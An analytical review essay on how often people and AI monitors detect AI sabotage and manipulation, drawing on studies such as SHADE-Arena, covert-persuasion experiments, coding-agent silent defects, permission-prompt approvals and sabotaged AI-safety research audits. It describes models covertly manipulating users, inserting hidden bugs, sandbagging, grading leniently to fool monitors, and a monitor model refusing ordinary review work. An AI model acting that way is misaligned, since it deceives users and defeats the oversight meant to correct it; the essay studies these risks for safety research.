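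Even a low rate of noticing can be useful if the same assistant misleads many people. If each user independently has a 13.2% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of 20 notices is 94% (1 − 0.868²⁰). With one user it is only 13.2%, so an organisation is more likely to discover an assistant that misleads all its staff than one that misleads a single executive about one important decision. This assumes that users report their doubts and that someone takes those reports seriously, which is harder if people also complain about honest assistants.

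People can be steered towards wrong answers even when they are paid for right ones. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people rewarded for correct quiz answers talked to a persuader who argued for a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded them more often than human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed. It raised their accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. But Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. A test based on a single short conversation may therefore overstate how easily a model can steer someone who uses it every day.

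### Telling people that the assistant is manipulating them

In October 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning during the conversation helps. The 488 participants asked an assistant running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on a topic they were unsure about, and it secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the assistant's goal than those of the 250 participants who saw no disclosures.

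The benefit is large, but the system didn't have to detect anything, because the labels came from the plan in which the assistant chose its tactic before writing each reply. Nobody would have such a plan for a real saboteur. Smith and colleagues also tried to recognise the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11. If researchers who know that an assistant is manipulative have trouble agreeing on which replies are manipulative, ordinary users will probably struggle to identify the tactics too.

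Users may still sense that something is wrong. One participant in an earlier interview study had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Even a vague suspicion like this may be enough to make someone seek a second opinion.

Smith and colleagues gave every participant a manipulative assistant, so the experiment can't show whether such warnings would also turn people against good advice. It also doesn't separate the effect of the general notice from that of the detailed labels. If the notice produced most of the effect, a permanent warning on every chatbot might help at first, but people would probably learn to ignore it.

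### Models in place of human reviewers

Anthropic's suite contains three other tests. The code sabotage test measures whether a model can insert serious bugs that a second model misses when reviewing its work. The sandbagging test measures whether a model trained to hide a dangerous ability during testing still hides it after safety training. The undermining oversight test measures whether a model that grades conversations for harm can grade them too leniently without making a monitor model suspicious.

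None of the three involves a human reviewer, although Anthropic says the monitor in the last one stands in for a human overseer. How well it does so depends on the model. In the code test, the attacker won about 10% of the time when Claude 3 Opus reviewed the code and about 1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A result with one model as the reviewer is therefore weak evidence about another model, and even weaker evidence about a person.

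SHADE-Arena, a set of tests from 2025, allows a direct comparison of people and models because both read the same material. It has 17 ordinary computer tasks, such as paying a user's debts from a bank account, each paired with a harmful side task for the AI agent to carry out in secret. The tasks take about 25 steps on average. A monitor who doesn't know the side task reads a transcript of what the agent said and did, and rates how suspicious the transcript looks. Anthropic counted a score of 80 out of 100 as a catch.

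Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* reports an AUROC of 0.87 for the best monitor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human annotators reached only 0.65, after spending an average of 103 minutes on each transcript. If suspicion scores for clean and sabotaged transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, as in a standard signal detection model, reviewers with an AUROC of 0.65 would have to flag about 62% of the clean transcripts to catch 80% of the sabotage. The same calculation gives about 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits Anthropic's report of a false-positive rate of over 20%, a rate Anthropic considers too high for real use.

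At the human annotators' pace of 103 minutes per transcript, reading 10,000 agent transcripts would take about 17,000 hours, and the readers would still miss much of the sabotage. But the annotators had only the raw transcript and the same instructions as the models. A real user knows what they asked for and may notice the consequences, such as a missing $5,000 in one of the tasks. Scale AI concludes that people need tools and training to work alongside AI monitors.

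The monitors also did far better when they could read the agent's private reasoning, detecting the harmful plan almost perfectly. This works only if the reasoning reveals the plan, which a reviewer can't count on with every model.

Monitors have improved since 2025, but a high AUROC can hide a low detection rate. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 reached an AUROC of 0.976 when it scored individual steps by an agent. A probe, which reads a model's internal activity, reached 0.980. Yet the probe caught 73% of the sabotage steps and Haiku only 35%. A monitor in use has one threshold, usually a strict one, but AUROC also counts lenient ones that would bury staff in false alarms. (These figures aren't comparable with the 0.87, which was for whole transcripts from different agents.)

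A more capable model may not make a better monitor either. The researchers also used Claude Opus 5.5 as a monitor on SHADE-Arena, but it often refused to answer, usually citing its policy on cyber content. When they counted refusals as unflagged steps, its AUROC was no better than chance.

### What developers test now

Anthropic has largely moved to automated monitors for sabotage. *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three tests of Claude Opus 4's ability to sabotage. One is SHADE-Arena, another asks the model to do deliberately poor research without a weaker model catching it, and the third examines how it chooses when to misbehave under patchy oversight. None of these repeats the 2024 experiment with human participants.

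The report does consider a similar danger, "decision sabotage within major governments", in which a model would shape the information that reaches officials to influence their decisions. Anthropic thinks the risk is low mainly because governments make limited use of the model and the model has no consistent goals of its own. It also expects that operators would have a fairly good chance of noticing, partly "through clumsy or inexplicable recommendations". A new human decision sabotage test could check this expectation about what human reviewers detect. Anthropic gives this reason less weight than the other two, which seems right given how readily some participants accepted bad advice in 2024.

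The need for such a test may be growing. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, points out that the models that evaluate Claude come largely from the Claude family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. People can supply an independent check. In a 2026 audit exercise, an automated auditor found only one of three saboteur models, and Anthropic needed a person to read the most worrying transcripts to catch the other two.

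Google DeepMind still tests manipulation on people, and on a much larger scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with a model that had a covert goal, or read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then measured changes in belief and whether participants would act on their view, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

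The model was generally more persuasive than the cards on investments and less so on health, where in one comparison it strengthened people's beliefs less than the cards did. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a company can't safely assume that a test in one country applies to its users in another. The study measured changes in belief and behaviour, which show that the model could influence people. It didn't measure how often people noticed the covert goal, so we don't know how many would have reported it.

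### Able to sabotage, or inclined to

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to mislead people, so its success shows that it can do so but not that it would without being told. Anthropic accepts this objection in its account of SHADE-Arena, but replies that the purpose was to measure capability. It adds that a model could acquire a motive if someone planted a hidden trigger in it, an attacker slipped it malicious instructions, or training accidentally gave it harmful goals.

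That reply is convincing for a test of reviewers, which needs planted sabotage just as other tests need planted errors. The detection rate H covers one part of the risk, and the inclination to sabotage covers another:

share of tasks with undetected sabotage = (share of tasks with sabotage) × (1 − H).

The more often sabotage happens, the higher the detection rate may need to be. Anthropic judges the likelihood of sabotage separately from the likelihood of catching it. In its 2025 report, the company argues that Claude Opus 4 can't reliably hide its actions on complex tasks, and also that the model is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again gives separate verdicts on the model's goals and its ability to deceive.

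In one condition of the DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the goal but didn't ask for manipulation, and told it not to deceive. The model used at least one of the techniques in 30.3% of its replies about public policy in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. It therefore had some inclination to manipulate without being told to, though the researchers had still given it the goal. More manipulation didn't consistently produce more influence, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, so counting suspicious-looking replies is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on users.

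Instructed sabotage may also differ from sabotage a model would attempt in pursuit of its own goal. An instructed model has to try in every conversation, even when it is unlikely to succeed. A model with its own goal could try only when the user seems tired or trusting, in which case the experiments would overestimate how often people notice. A model told to sabotage may also do it badly, so the experiments may not show how often people would notice skilled sabotage. Anthropic says it isn't highly confident that its 2025 tests drew out Claude Opus 4's full ability, and thinks better prompting could noticeably improve the results.

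## Programmers supervising agents that fail silently

Few users would study an agent's work for as long as SHADE-Arena's transcript readers did. A programmer who gives a coding agent a task often does something else while it runs and then looks at the result. Besides judging whether the work is right, as they would with a single answer, the programmer has to decide when to look and which of the agent's many steps to check, and the screen may show only some of those steps.

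A step can also look harmless on its own when the whole task has gone wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user allows both the tool and the recipient, but someone who sees only this final request can't know that the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

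### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers find an agent's mistakes when nothing visibly fails. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when they were busy, when the stakes were low, or after the AI had done well a few times. One read little of a coding agent's work "unless it is not working". Some cut back on checking deliberately, but others realised only afterwards that they had done so, for example when an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist.

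People who wait for something to break will miss errors that break nothing. In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two of them. For another two it had a silent defect, which means that the code was wrong but passed the supplied checks. For the last two it failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. (McAleese and colleagues also had people insert bugs into code, but their reviewers weren't working with the system that wrote it.)

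Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could move on, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. The tasks came in two rounds of three, and participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

The researchers logged prompts, edits, test runs, keystrokes and cursor movements. Smart glasses tracked participants' gaze, and a watch recorded their heart activity and breathing. After each task, participants rated, from 1 to 5, how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions and how confident they were that the code met every requirement.

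Dissanayake and colleagues use this data to measure three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight, in this experiment, means finding and fixing the planted defect.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. They rated it at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. Average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for unfixed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second.

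Participants readily identified the visible failures, but the task almost guaranteed this because they couldn't continue until the checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues give no detection rate for these failures and report confidence only for the silent defects. They also don't say how often participants objected to correct code or damaged it, so there is no false-alarm rate.

### A refund that the code ignored

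In one task, called BILLING, the agent had to write a function that works out each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The correct rule is

total = approved charges − refunds,

with cancelled charges left out. The planted defect made the function leave out refunds as well. Whether a test reveals this depends on what goes into it, as these made-up amounts show:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
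|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $30 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

Someone could run the first two tests many times and only become more confident in the code. The second even looks careful because it covers a special case. The third exposes the defect, but the participant still has to notice that $50 is wrong, correct the code and test it again. Reading the code closely would also reveal the defect.

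Nine of the 12 people who got the faulty version of BILLING fixed it, but only one of 12 fixed the faulty version of another task, CONFLICTS. The CONFLICTS function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes. A test would show this only if one class ended exactly when the next began. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant. Average confidence was 4.50 for BILLING and 4.08 for CONFLICTS, a small difference given how much worse people did on CONFLICTS.

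### How participants missed the defects

Few people did nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases they made at least one check beyond the required ones. The 43 failures happened at these stages:

| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
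| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

A generic check might be rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a risk specific to the task. When participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, they fixed it in 26 of 35 cases (74%). Helping programmers choose tests might therefore be more effective than reminding them to be careful. But the 74% may partly reflect skill, since a programmer who can design the right test is probably also better at interpreting the result.

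More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Some of this improvement could be due to practice, but they had also seen their first-round results, and one said a failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The first-round figure is probably closer to how people perform without such a warning.

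Heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. Across all the tasks, participants' eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect, but the pattern reversed among the 16 people who fixed one and missed the other. Time was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. However, the extra minutes may partly be a result of catching the defect, since fixing it takes time.

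Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful than ratings of confidence. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded. They gave this rating afterwards, so finding a bug may have made them feel thorough.

Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If the extra care had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate before any visible failure in the round, so a fall to 9% is hard to explain that way. The 11 cases also came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

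### Reading the record of a web agent

Programmers can run the code an agent writes, but when an agent has gathered information from websites, the user may have only its answer and a record of the steps it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its actions alongside screenshots.

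In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct, and could always open the full record. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The designs covered different tasks, with only two wrong answers each, so the ranking is tentative. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said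 the process looked reasonable, which supports the ranking. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and a flowchart shows the plan much more clearly than it shows the misreading.

For the third study, the researchers combined the best features in a new interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the record. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with a version of the original, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

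| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because nobody rejected a correct answer with it, whereas two people did with the original.

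The new interface therefore saved time but also made people more confident in the errors they missed. Its green ticks may partly explain this confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

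### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

In those studies the agent made its own mistakes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a website tries to manipulate the agent. Dark patterns are page designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. The researchers built 16 web pages, each with one dark pattern and an ordinary task such as buying a product or posting a comment.

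The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, and skipped ahead if they disagreed with its actions. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about manipulation.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
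|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

Tang and colleagues write that people did better as overseers in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that people did better in 10, the same in four and worse in two. Each figure is based on only about 11 people.

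Much of the improvement may have come from the agent. In an earlier phase, with nobody watching, Operator avoided the other 11 dark patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the five listed separately. On those five, overseers avoided 54% on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it was the most robust agent they had tested. Overseers might have done worse with an agent that didn't stop to ask.

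Participants could also avoid a dark pattern without noticing it. They said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product or tab the agent had picked. They often avoided the manipulation by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms without scrolling through them. Because every page contained a dark pattern, the experiment can't show how often such caution would stop a harmless task.

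### Why an approval rate is not a detection rate

Many agents ask for permission before certain actions, which leaves less to the user's initiative. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has asked before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

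These figures don't mean that users miss 97% of dangerous actions. If p is the share of prompts that are dangerous, and users reject a share H of the dangerous ones and F of the safe ones, then

share of all prompts rejected = Hp + F(1 − p).

Very different reviewers can produce the same 3% rejection rate:

| Prompts that are dangerous | Dangerous prompts rejected (H) | Safe prompts rejected (F) | All prompts approved |
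|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 1% | 90% | 2.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 10% | 2.9% | 97% |

The reviewer in the first row is perfect, and the one in the last row misses nine dangerous actions in ten. The approval rate does limit H to at most 3% divided by p. If a tenth of the prompts were dangerous, users could be catching at most 30% of them. But if dangerous prompts are rare, which seems likely, this limit is too high to be of much use.

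Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, and suggests that users examine plans more closely than individual commands. That is plausible, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so comparing the two doesn't show how many dangerous commands users let through.

An approval rate also leaves out actions that nobody reviewed. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user couldn't have made an informed choice.

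Asking users how carefully they review doesn't establish how effective their review is either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. This measures perceived oversight, and in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people's confidence ratings were a poor guide to their success.

### Dangerous actions planted among the prompts

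Anthropic measured H directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the idea that people stop reading the prompts, although testers who reached 50 prompts may also have worked differently from the rest.

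The sample is large, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how often they rejected safe commands, so the detection rate alone doesn't show how well they could tell unsafe commands from safe ones. The company had an interest in the outcome, because it was announcing "auto mode", in which an automated classifier replaces most prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it had wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions in ordinary internal use, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

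In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people using compromised agents in everyday and professional scenarios. Detection was similarly low, with only 8.6% of participants perceiving the attack and 2.7% correctly identifying it. Many of those who sensed a problem would therefore have struggled to report what it was.

Hossain and colleagues counted both missed dangers and false alarms. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. The most basic showed a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, and the third also included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth presented the same facts as the third, but connected them in a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice example, it would say that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and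 that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Treating a rejection as a flag gives the following figures for sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c):

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests rejected | Safe requests rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
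| Statement of consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

More information seems to have made people better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and also more willing to object. Most of the improvement came before the final step. After adjustment, the statement of consequences reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

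Users may catch fewer unsafe requests at work than the volunteers did, partly because the volunteers were readier to object. They rejected between 8% and 14% of safe requests, while Claude Code users reject only 3% of all prompts. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave people frequent reasons to stay alert. If only 1% were unsafe and the volunteers behaved the same way, about one rejection in 20 would stop an unsafe request, with either the most basic interface or the best one. Users who kept finding that they had rejected safe requests would probably start to approve more.

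## Reviewers searching research for planted flaws and sabotage

The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues judged one request at a time, but research reviewers must judge a whole project. Journals have long relied on such reviewers. AI companies may also come to rely on them, because leading developers plan to have AI systems do much of their research, including AI safety research. An AI system working against its developers could then corrupt the studies meant to expose it. Researchers have planted errors in medical papers and sabotage in AI safety projects, and on average reviewers missed most of the flaws in both.

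### Medical papers with planted errors

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on a trial with 607 peer reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. One major error was biased randomisation, which means assigning patients to treatments in a way that could favour one group.

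Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Some had face-to-face or self-taught training before the later papers, but it made little difference. The number of reviewers ranged from 418 to 522 per paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers.

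The reviewers had enough time. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier paper on the same trial, reports that they had three weeks for each paper, were unpaid, and knew that the papers were part of a study. They spent just under two hours on a review on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which compares several trials of this kind.

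But the researchers hadn't asked the reviewers to list every error, and a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop reading. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, did this in a different BMJ test, in which the editor had put eight errors into one paper. In her letter *Peer review not yet sunk* (Times Higher Education, 2015), she says she listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more, but they never asked. She would score poorly on a count of errors found, although she had given the editors enough to reject the paper.

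This objection probably explains some of the low rate in the 2008 trial, but it doesn't apply to the reviewers who did not recommend rejection. They hadn't found a fatal flaw that would give them reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than the others. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation in any of the three papers, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection. Missing the errors is presumably why many of them didn't recommend rejection. These reviewers are a bigger problem for a journal than the ones who stopped early, because their mistakes let a bad paper through.

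### Language models on the same papers

In 2026 a group led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave the papers from the 2008 trial to 15 language models. Geekweek, a Polish technology site, describes the results, which the group published in the medRxiv preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, and the weakest found more than half. Rust's group puts the human rate at 27%, slightly below the rates for major errors, perhaps because it also counts minor errors.

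The models might have remembered the original papers from training. To check this, the group planted errors in 58 clinical trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. The best result was higher, at 99%.

The comparison with people is still not quite fair. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that a language model keeps looking for errors after it has found a serious one. The models can also draw on current guidelines for clinical trials, some of which weren't in wide use in 2008. A fairer test would give today's reviewers the same papers and ask them to list every error.

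The models also reported problems in 14% to 29% of cases in papers that nobody had altered. It's hard to say how many of these reports were false alarms. The models' most common criticism of unaltered articles in leading medical journals was that the results didn't support the conclusions well enough, and a human expert might agree with some of their criticisms. The 2008 trial can't provide a human rate for comparison because every paper in it had planted errors.

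### Errors that are too easy to find

A detection rate of 96% could mean that the models are excellent reviewers or that these errors are easy for them to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran into this problem when he planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set of errors was so basic that the models he tried caught them immediately, so the test didn't distinguish good systems from mediocre ones.

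He had to make the errors harder to catch, partly by deleting text. For example, he removed one paper's explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. On the new set, the best system (GPT-5.5) caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. A reviewer has to know what the paper should have contained to notice a deletion, whereas a wrong number may conflict with something else in the paper.

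Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in the run where it caught 71 planted errors, and 704 in a run without extended reasoning, where it caught 66. Nobody checked whether the other comments were right, and an editor would have to read every comment to find the correct ones.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs experiment designs from published machine-learning papers with copies that each contain one added methodological flaw. The typical edit changed only 2% of a design of about 1,050 words. To remove easy cases, the researchers dropped pairs that a panel of models had solved, which left 1,858. Models were shown both versions, in each order, and had to choose the sounder one. The best models chose correctly in both orders for 78% to 79% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Even a perfect judge might not reach 100%, because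 human validators estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid.

When the models chose the flawed design, it was often because it looked more specific or closer to common practice. Reviewers may therefore struggle most with bad choices that look normal. Test designers who want every planted error to be indisputable may include few errors of this kind, but a saboteur would have good reason to use them.

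### Twelve sabotaged research projects

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) let a saboteur choose the flaws. A human researcher played a future AI saboteur because current AI systems can't yet do every research task alone. Most of the team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The researcher got ten new questions about AI safety, each with a short explanation of why it mattered and, in most cases, a computing budget. The researcher first did an honest project on each question and wrote a report. For nine of the questions, the researcher then redid the project, trying to reach a different main conclusion without being caught. Three of those nine had two sabotaged versions, which made 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones in total. Software logged file changes and typed commands throughout.

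The researcher told the organisers about all 33 planted flaws. Shenoy and colleagues classed 17 as major, meaning that the main conclusion would stay badly distorted unless someone corrected them. The other 16 did less damage to the project, for example by weakening a secondary result.

Twenty-five auditors with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety did 104 audits, three to six for each project. They had 90 minutes of active work per project and could look at the report, code, results and logs. They could also rerun the code or run new experiments with unlimited computing, and the clock stopped while these ran. They could use any AI agent released by 1 June 2026, and in most cases they started with two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8.

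Shenoy and colleagues told the auditors that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and that the sabotage could be a bug, a bad experimental design, a misleading report, or an answer to a different question from the one asked. Reasonable mistakes that left the main conclusion unchanged didn't count as sabotage. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, the auditors estimated the probability that the project was sabotaged and made five specific guesses about how, each with a proposed fix.

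This measures suspicion and identification separately. An auditor fully identified a flaw if their proposed fix would resolve it, and partly identified it if their diagnosis was incomplete. Two automated graders scored the guesses, and a person decided when the graders disagreed.

### How suspicious the auditors were

After 90 minutes, reviewers' median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. Their AUROC was 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77). People who read SHADE-Arena transcripts did only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.65.

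The interval is wide enough to include both 0.5, the score expected from guessing, and 0.77, which would match the experts who checked EduPanel's scores. The study therefore doesn't prove that auditors can't recognise sabotaged research, though it gives little reason to think they do it well. The result also depends a good deal on which projects are included, as the AUROC falls to 0.51 without the first four research questions.

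An organisation that used these probabilities would have to choose how much suspicion counts as a flag. None of the thresholds works well:

| Probability that counts as a flag | Flagged when sabotaged | Flagged when honest | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 audits (82%) | 36 of 49 audits (73%) | 0.28 |
| 50% | 30 of 55 (55%) | 17 of 49 (35%) | 0.51 |
| 70% | 12 of 55 (22%) | 10 of 49 (20%) | 0.05 |

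With a threshold of 30%, the organisation would catch most of the sabotage but also accuse nearly three in four honest researchers. With a threshold of 70%, it would accuse fewer people, but its flags would be almost unrelated to guilt. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only 1.6% of flags at the 50% threshold would be correct.

The auditors' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 for sabotage, 0 for honest work), so lower is better. The auditors scored 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always answering 50%. More time may have helped a little. The AUROC rose from 0.51 at 30 minutes to 0.59 at 90 minutes, but the 95% interval for this change runs from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.24.

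### One flaw found and the others missed

Auditors had 155 opportunities to identify a flaw, counting each flaw in a sabotaged project once for every time an auditor reviewed that project. They fully identified the flaw in 27 cases (17%), partly identified it in 14 (9%) and missed it in 114 (74%).

Auditors fully identified 14 of the 33 flaws at least once, identified three more only in part, and missed the other 16 entirely, although at least three people looked at each project. In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects (58%), the auditor didn't identify any major flaw, even partly.

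On average, the auditors fully identified 21% of the planted flaws, a little less than the 29% to 33% of major errors that the BMJ's reviewers found. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the auditors had several advantages, including the code, the logs, AI help and a warning that sabotage was likely. However, someone was trying to hide the flaws from them, which may have outweighed these advantages.

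One project shows how an audit can succeed and still leave the conclusion wrong. It tested whether an AI model can predict the effects of finetuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. The honest version found that it can, to some extent. A model trained for the task predicted the results with about half the error of one without that training that had the same information (0.238 compared with 0.462). In the sabotaged version, the trained model did better than the untrained one for only 3 of 48 finetuned models, so the approach appeared to fail.

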